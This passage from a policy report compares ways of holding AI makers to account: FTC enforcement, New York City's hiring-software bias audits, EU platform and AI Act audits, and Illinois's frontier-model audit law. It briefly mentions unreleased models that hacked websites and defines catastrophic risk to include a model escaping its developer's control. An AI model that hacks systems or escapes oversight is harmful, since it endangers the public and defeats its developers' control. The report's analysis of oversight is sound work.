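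Nobody outside the FTC has a right to see the evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, though one of its definitions still refers to the provision by name. Subscribers get an email saying the FTC found no proof for the 98% claim, but the email omits the 74.5% and 53.2% figures.

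EPIC and another advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require Workado to have third parties test its detector. The FTC declined, replying that evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. Workado can therefore meet the order with its own tests if qualified people conduct them objectively.

### Enforcement instead of audits

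The main advantage of enforcement is that it can start at once. Texas needed no new AI law, as Manatt points out, and neither agency needed a profession of licensed auditors. Enforcement can also put the burden of proof on the company. The FTC had to show only that Workado lacked support for its figure when it advertised, not that the figure was false. If regulators applied the same rule to a claim of 1 in 100,000, the company would have to produce the 300,000 clean checks or drop the number.

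Enforcement is slow, however. Workado's advertisements ran from November 2022 to June 2024, and the final order came 14 months after they stopped. The order includes no fine or refund. Workado could face a civil penalty, of up to $53,088 per violation, only if it breaches the order.

Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing a problem. A nurse who spots a false line in a summary can report it, but nobody can tell from one error whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. A company that publishes no figure is also harder to challenge than one that publishes a bad one. Illinois has tried to address vaguer assurances by banning misleading safety statements, but a company can still say nothing. A mandatory audit would produce a finding whether or not the company wanted to advertise it.

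Political priorities matter as well. In December 2024 the FTC approved an order banning Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that generates customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented. A year later the agency withdrew the order, its first such step under a White House plan to review past orders that burden AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported that only two of the FTC's five seats were filled at the time, both by Republicans.

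The FTC does not appear to have withdrawn any order about an advertised accuracy rate, which was not the issue in Rytr. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says the agency will keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. But the original complaint also objected that Rytr's tool could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy, and the agency now says those facts broke no law. Its approach leaves a company answerable for false claims about its product, but makes it harder to hold the company responsible for false statements the product generates for users. The 2021 truthfulness proposal was mainly about these generated statements.

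Less than ten months after dropping the Rytr order as a burden on innovation, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the agency's confirmation and said the investigation had begun that summer. Twelve days after the subpoenas, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

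These powers go beyond those of an auditor who works by agreement, because a company cannot decline to answer. Consumer law applies less clearly, since the incidents behind the inquiry include unreleased models that hacked websites, which differs from misleading advertising. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare the companies' promises with what they knew, as it did with Workado, but a claim that a model is "safe" includes no figure to test.

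States are using similar laws. At least eight sued OpenAI in the same week as the subpoenas, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT. A lawsuit can make internal documents public in court, whereas an FTC investigation that ends without a case may reveal little beyond the fact that it took place.

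## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software

New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI when it began enforcing its law on hiring software in July 2023. The auditors check whether the software favours some groups of applicants over others.

### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. This could include a program that ranks CVs, but not a spreadsheet or spam filter. The law covers job candidates only if they have applied for a specific post linked to an office in the city, so it does not cover software that searches a database for people to approach.

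An employer can use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and what qualities it will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but employers need not offer one, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

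Most employers rent their software from a vendor, but the law makes employers responsible for the audit because the city has little authority over software companies based elsewhere. A vendor can hire an auditor itself and give its customers the report. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the vendor or the employer or have a material financial interest in either. Auditors need no licence, and the city keeps no list of approved ones, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

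### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the software puts forward 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The auditor also calculates ratios for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations of sex and race.

Separate averages for sex and race can hide a large gap for people in a particular combination of the two. The city's rule includes a sample audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women. In small groups, one applicant's score can change the ratio a lot. The sample has four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored well, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored badly, the ratio would have been 0.67. An auditor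 may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some of this noise but leaves the smallest groups without a result.

When software scores applicants instead of simply accepting or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores most of the distribution of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but men have all of the top 20 scores. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

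Auditors can also pool data from many employers that use the same software, but an employer that relies on the result must have contributed any data it has. Suppose one employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. The other employers together have 4,900 applicants of each sex and select half of each group. The pooled ratio is 0.99, and the first employer can post that figure.

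The law sets no pass mark. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*, a study of how employers responded to the law, that the city requires the same calculation but leaves out the threshold. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 can publish it, keep using the software and comply fully with Local Law 144, although it may still be breaking other laws against discrimination. The city was counting on publicity to make employers want fairer software, since applicants could avoid employers with bad results.

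### 391 employers and 18 audits

Publicity can work only if applicants can find the audits. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers, notices to candidates from 13, and both from only 11.

Of the 391 employers, 267 were hiring in New York at the time. Among those, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent by email. Even so, the students were trained to search and had half an hour for each employer, and they often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages.

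Wright and colleagues say that nobody can conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. They use the term "null compliance" for when an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the law required one. They list seven possible explanations. The right-hand column of the table applies the text of the law and the city's rule to each.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
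|---|---|
| It uses no hiring software | No |
| It uses covered software but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its software is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes, if it is using the software |
| It sends its notices by email or post | Not by doing so, but the audit summary must still be online |
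| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the audit summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many of the 391 employers use covered software. Compliance was 100% if only the 18 employers with audits needed them, but 10% if 180 did.

The third explanation in the table causes the most trouble, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Under the city's rule, software "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the software's score at 40%, and interviews and experience at 30% each, needs an audit, but another could use the same software without one by weighting the score and the interview at 35% each. Applicants don't see these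 weights. When the research team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that it did not need to.

### The audits that employers kept to themselves

The published audits looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. These ratios came from 13 different reports, because some of the 18 audits were employers' copies of their vendor's report. The reports also left out 20% of ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups, under the 2% rule.

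The software may be that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the software in New York. This is what one would expect to see if employers were hiding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they are.

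Employers have a reason to withhold their audits. Doing so risks a city fine of at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and to anyone who wants to sue. A lawyer might reasonably advise that the fine is the smaller risk, particularly if the city is unlikely to impose it.

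The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. It is unknown whether this made its hiring fairer, because no one has to audit the human recruiters who replaced the software.

### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

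These were only potential violations, and several may have involved the same company. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells audits of this kind, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city therefore missed problems among employers that had at least tried to comply, and the comparison did not cover employers that had published no audit.

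According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office about potential violations.

The state auditors also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer the complaint was about.

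Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks people who complain for the software's name and type, but an applicant who received no notice has no way of knowing either. This makes secret use of unaudited software, the most serious violation, the hardest to report.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Having searched so little, it would not have seen much evidence either way. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of audits and more help from the technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported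 violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

Sources disagree on whether the department could have investigated on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to do so, while the Comptroller, according to Timko and Schmidt, holds that the law allows proactive enforcement. The law's text does not require a complaint before a case can be brought, but it gives inspectors no specific right to examine an employer's software.

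Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has since become the department's commissioner, in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and expect more aggressive enforcement. Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). A larger department could carry out the searches it turned down in 2025, though Levine's other priorities, such as pricing and subscriptions, will also need staff. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect employees. These changes leave in place the definition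 that lets employers decide they are exempt.

### What a better law could fix

Much of what went wrong comes from how New York wrote this law. Wright and colleagues would extend it to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers using the same software would then have the same duties. But the change would also remove a reason employers now have to rely less on the software, and some of them may be better off relying on it less.

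They also suggest that employers publish audits in a standard format in a common repository, so that applicants could find them easily and researchers could follow the ratios over time. The repository would reveal a missing audit only if the city also knew who was using the software, so I would add a duty to register the software itself.

A pass mark would protect applicants better, but it would unfairly fail some employers by chance. If software treated everyone alike and selected half of all applicants, a group of 20 people would still fall below a ratio of 0.8 about 13% of the time. Employers would also have more reason to hide a failure, unless the law gave some protection to those that published a bad result and fixed the problem.

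The required calculations could also cover more kinds of bias. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias, over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. New York's audit would not have detected this bias, because it measures only bias by sex, race and ethnicity.

### What any audit law would face

Other problems would remain under a much better law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the New York law to show that somebody must decide how an auditor gets access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. New York left much of this to the auditor, including whether to examine only the software or the whole hiring process. The choice can change the result, because recruiters may reject more of the women even if the software recommends men and women equally often.

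An auditor can do every calculation correctly and still miss a problem in records it never received. Employers and the auditors they hire usually cannot inspect the vendor's model or training data, as Wright and colleagues note. In one of the city's examples, the vendor collects the hiring data and gives it to the auditor. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection also lets employers limit the data to a particular region or period, and says only that the audit should explain why.

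An audit under New York City's law remains valid for one year, but the law does not specify whether software counts as the same tool after the vendor updates the model. An employer could therefore post an audit in January and use a substantially different model by March.

Finally, somebody has to check the auditors. The city found 1 problem when it reviewed 32 companies' audits, and the state found 17 in the same audits, so a published report is of limited use to a regulator that lacks the skill or time to question it. A regulator can more easily tell whom to check when a law covers a few large developers instead of every employer in a city, but reading the developers' audits properly may well be harder.

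## European audits of online platforms and AI products

New York City left each employer to decide whether it needed an audit, but under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services need one. It designates the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. After the latest designations, in August 2026, the list had 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

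The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as products. It requires high-risk systems to be checked before they go on sale, but for most kinds, the company that made the system does the check itself.

### The rules for platform audits

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the auditor assesses whether a platform complied with its duties. Some duties are specific, such as telling people what happened to their complaints. Others are broad, such as reducing "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to children. The platform must answer the auditor's questions and provide access to the relevant data and premises.

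Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a firm cannot audit a platform if it sold that platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any for the next 12. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. But the platform still chooses the firm, and no authority licenses DSA auditors. The platform itself has to verify that its auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

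Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. With limited assurance, a lower level, accountants report only that they came across no sign of a problem.

The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each duty. The conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks, and "negative" if it did not comply. A single negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has one month to adopt a plan that either follows the auditor's recommendations or justifies ignoring them. Auditors who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

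Platforms supply the benchmarks for their own audits. The law requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and each platform proposes what that means for its own service. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) welcomes the disclosure of these benchmarks because it at least lets readers see what the auditor measured against. An auditor can object to a weak benchmark but has no official one to replace it with.

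### Why almost every platform gets a negative opinion

In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, 18 of 19 services received negative conclusions, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Wikipedia was the exception. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG conducted most of the audits.

The second round, a year later, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted 19 negative overall opinions. The pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive opinion with comments. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either service. KPMG is a DSA auditor, so its analysis partly describes its own work.

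These overall opinions make the platforms look worse than the detailed results do. Where auditors reached a conclusion on a duty, 79% of conclusions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. If an audit covers 80 duties and a platform has an independent 6% chance of failing each one, its chance of passing them all is 0.94^80, or less than 1%. With a 2% chance of failing each duty, it would still pass them all only about one time in five. Because nearly every platform fails, the overall opinion does little to help the public tell careful platforms from careless ones.

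The results for individual duties are more useful, though auditors seem to find breaches most easily where the law is most exact. A platform must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can check the dates in a sample of reports, and 43% of the platforms received a negative conclusion on this duty. On the much vaguer duty to reduce systemic risks, only 9% received a negative conclusion, and another 43% received comments. KPMG attributes the many comments to the broad and subjective way people interpret the systemic risk rules.

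Auditors also differ in whether they examine a company's internal controls or test the outcomes directly. KPMG found that auditors did not consistently disclose in their reports which method they had used for each duty. The controls at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, were never good enough to support a conclusion on their own. No platform's controls were mature enough for an auditor to rely on them alone when checking recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees.

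Such differences can matter even when the results look the same. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked eight platforms' rules on disclosing paid influencer posts. All eight passed, but the auditors apparently interpreted the duty differently, and some apparently checked it more rigorously than others.

Negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round of audits to 6% in the second, which could mean that platforms improved, auditors became more lenient, or both. Negative conclusions about recommender systems disappeared, yet KPMG says many platforms still give too little detail about how they weight the factors behind a recommendation. Some auditors may be treating problems as comments that others would treat as breaches.

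Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined 19 platforms' audit reports and found significant challenges in how auditors verified transparency reports, in which platforms publish figures about their own moderation. KPMG found figures that did not match the company's internal data, and reports that left out how often automated moderation makes mistakes.

### How the audits compare with the Commission's decisions

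The Commission can investigate platforms itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Its actions can be compared with the second-round audits, although the two did not always cover the same period.

| Service | Second-round audit | Commission action |
|---|---|---|
| X | Negative overall, but no negative conclusion on any single duty | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| AliExpress | Negative overall | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
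| Temu | No report published by December 2025 | €200 million fine, 2026 |
| TikTok | Negative overall | Binding commitments on advertising, 2025 |
| Facebook and Instagram | No overall opinion | Several investigations open at the time |
| Stripchat | Positive | Investigation into protection of children opened, May 2025 |

X's first audit shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. The auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions even on duties that the Commission was investigating, including systemic risk duties. This broke with the practice that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through an industry group, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X then changed auditors, and AliExpress was the only other service of the 19 audited in both rounds to do so.

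The timing does not prove that X changed auditors because of FTI's conclusions. But KPMG reports that X's second-round audit contained no negative conclusion on any duty, and the overall opinion was negative only because of the number of open investigations. At about the same time, the Commission fined X for misleading users with verification badges and for shortcomings in its public archive of advertisements (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). The investigation began before the second audit period, so X may have fixed some of the problems by then.

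The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of open investigations, while X's auditor gave a negative one for the same reason. Auditors also reached no conclusion on whether four of the 23 services had done enough about systemic risks. They have some reason for caution, because an audit firm could face claims from its client or from investors if a later ruling contradicts its opinion. But withholding an opinion leaves the public without an independent view where the regulator suspects a problem, and FTI's first audit of X shows that an auditor can give one in such cases.

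The EU fined AliExpress for failing to crack down on unsafe and counterfeit goods, and the fine covered conduct until at least June 2025 (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. Its audits had been negative overall in both rounds, but so had those of nearly every other service. Only two of the 23 services received a negative conclusion on reducing systemic risks, and KPMG did not name them in its breakdown.

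Temu's missing report points to a more basic weakness, which is that requiring an audit informs the public only if the company publishes the result. In this case, the Commission imposed a fine for similar failures within months.

The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant with its duty to protect children for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that checks would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites, but FTI rejected the argument. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting children give auditors a firmer criterion for this duty, but only the regulator can make a platform change anything.

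### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The company has until January 2027 to comply. The first designated platforms published their audits about 19 months after designation. ChatGPT's would appear in spring 2028 on the same timetable.

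That audit will check whether the service has assessed and reduced risks to areas such as elections, public health and children, as the DSA requires. It will not establish whether ChatGPT's answers are true, because false answers matter under the DSA only as far as they contribute to those risks. The auditor will also have less to check than for a social network, because several duties, including those on handling users' complaints, do not apply to search engines.

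Audits can already cover chatbots built into larger services. X must assess the risks of its built-in chatbot, Grok, and the Commission is investigating whether Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir found that X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly described them as content made elsewhere. An auditor who accepts a company's description of a risk could miss the part the company creates.

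*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate the system afterwards.

### AI products that companies assess themselves

The AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Others are safety components of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually its maker) must complete a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

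A notified body is a private certifier that an EU member state has designated to carry out such assessments. Most stand-alone systems don't need one.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest certificate | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and most other stand-alone uses | The provider | No certificate | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years | 2 December 2027 |
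| Other biometric systems | A notified body | Four years | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the product's own law, often a notified body | Five years | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet a law's requirements. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can avoid an outside assessment by following them in full. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority carries out any outside assessment instead of a notified body.

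The EU lets the maker of a program that ranks job applicants assess it without an outside auditor, whereas New York City requires an independent audit every year. The EU assessment covers far more than the impact ratios New York requires, and regulators can demand the documents behind it. Whether a broad self-assessment protects applicants better than a narrow outside audit depends largely on how often regulators check those documents.

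The 2026 amendments clarify that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. The manufacturer can assess the product itself if the product's own law allows self-assessment under harmonised standards and the manufacturer has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements. Otherwise, it must use a notified body.

Where a notified body does assess a system, the law allows it to inspect the training and test data, and to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model and its parameters. This comes close to the white-box access that few outside evaluators of frontier models have had.

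The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Notified bodies that already certify other products can assess AI in those products under a simplified procedure, but they must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start.

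### When a change requires a new assessment

Unlike New York's law, the AI Act specifies, at least in principle, when an updated tool needs a new audit. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

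Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It planned to retrain the software each month on new applications and described the limits of that retraining in its technical documents, so the monthly updates do not count as substantial modifications. If the company later replaces the underlying model with one it had not planned for, and the change affects accuracy, the software needs a new assessment. It also needs one if the company starts selling it to landlords to rank tenants for public housing, even if the code stays the same.

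The rule spares companies a new assessment for every small update, but it gives them a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A company that assesses its own system also decides whether a change is substantial, even though it wants to avoid the work of a new assessment. For a certified biometric system, the provider must tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a new assessment is necessary. This is a better safeguard if the company reports the change or the notified body has the technical means to detect it.

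### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers four main risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

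With two exceptions, the Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for these risks, in addition to the company's own tests.

A company can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. For example, it might release a cheaper version that scores no higher than its predecessor on tests of dangerous abilities. This avoids paying outsiders to repeat the same work, but the company makes the comparison itself, so if its tests miss a new ability, it may wrongly conclude that no outside evaluation is needed.

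The other exception applies if the company searches early enough and still finds no qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) proposed a similar rule while the Code was still a draft. It recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search, so that new evaluators could count on having customers. A company that uses the exception must account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment and explain the missing evaluation to the AI Office.

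Soder and Oueslati also answered the objection that compulsory assessments would slow innovation. A carmaker can demand safety certificates from its suppliers, but a small European company that builds on a large developer's model usually has to accept the developer's terms. An independent assessment would provide the evidence that such a company cannot demand itself.

Even when no exception applies, the outside evaluators produce only part of the evidence. The company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Code lets it use internal staff to check whether it followed its safety framework. Evaluators who find a dangerous ability therefore have no say over whether the company releases the model.

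### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

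The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of many finished AI systems. It alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (except in areas such as regulated products and law enforcement) and systems that form part of very large platforms or search engines. ChatGPT falls into both categories. For these systems, AI Office staff can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question employees. They can also appoint outside auditors, and the AI Office can recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules.

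These auditors would answer to the regulator, unlike a platform's auditor under the DSA. The AI Office will also be responsible for any third-party assessment that a high-risk system under its supervision needs before sale. It will delegate the work to notified bodies acting on the Commission's behalf, so the company will have less control over who assesses its system, although it will still pay the notified body directly.

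### What the certifier of PIP's breast implants missed

The notified-body system has long been used in other industries. Its best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later went to prison.

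PIP had a valid certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. TÜV had examined the design documents and PIP's quality system, which described how the company was supposed to make its implants. It made eight visits, all announced in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records. Comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold would probably have exposed the fraud.

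Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but that the law at the time imposed no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. However, a certifier had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because it saw no sign that TÜV had reason to be suspicious.

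In 2020, however, the same German court held in a different case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Courts in different countries, and sometimes in the same one, therefore disagreed about what the same certifier owed patients. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state covers them, but national law determines whether someone harmed by a certified system can sue the certifier.

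The EU tightened its rules for medical devices after the scandal. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of some products. These rules will also apply to medical devices that contain AI. For stand-alone biometric systems, the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows extra tests, but does not require unannounced visits by the notified body. Regulators can carry out surprise inspections, but they have many other companies to watch.

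PIP's deception resembles the switch that worried Evans and colleagues, in which a company has one AI system certified and sells another. Examining the submitted model's parameters would not expose the switch, just as studying PIP's approved gel would not have revealed what was in the implants. The certifier would have to test the system customers use, without the company knowing which requests were its tests.

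## Illinois's yearly audit of frontier AI developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their safety frameworks, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets developers use their own staff. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state law to require third-party audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The Senate had passed it 52 to 5, and the House passed it unamended, 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

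### Which companies and risks the Act covers

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. Only "large" frontier developers need an audit, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

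The Act covers only catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a million people wrong tax advice or one that lonely teenagers come to depend on.

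From January 2027, large frontier developers must also register with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The agency will publish a list of those that register. Anyone will be able to compare the list with the audits that companies have published, whereas in New York City outsiders could not tell whether an employer without an audit needed one. The list will omit any company that wrongly decides it is below the threshold and doesn't register.

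### What the auditor does

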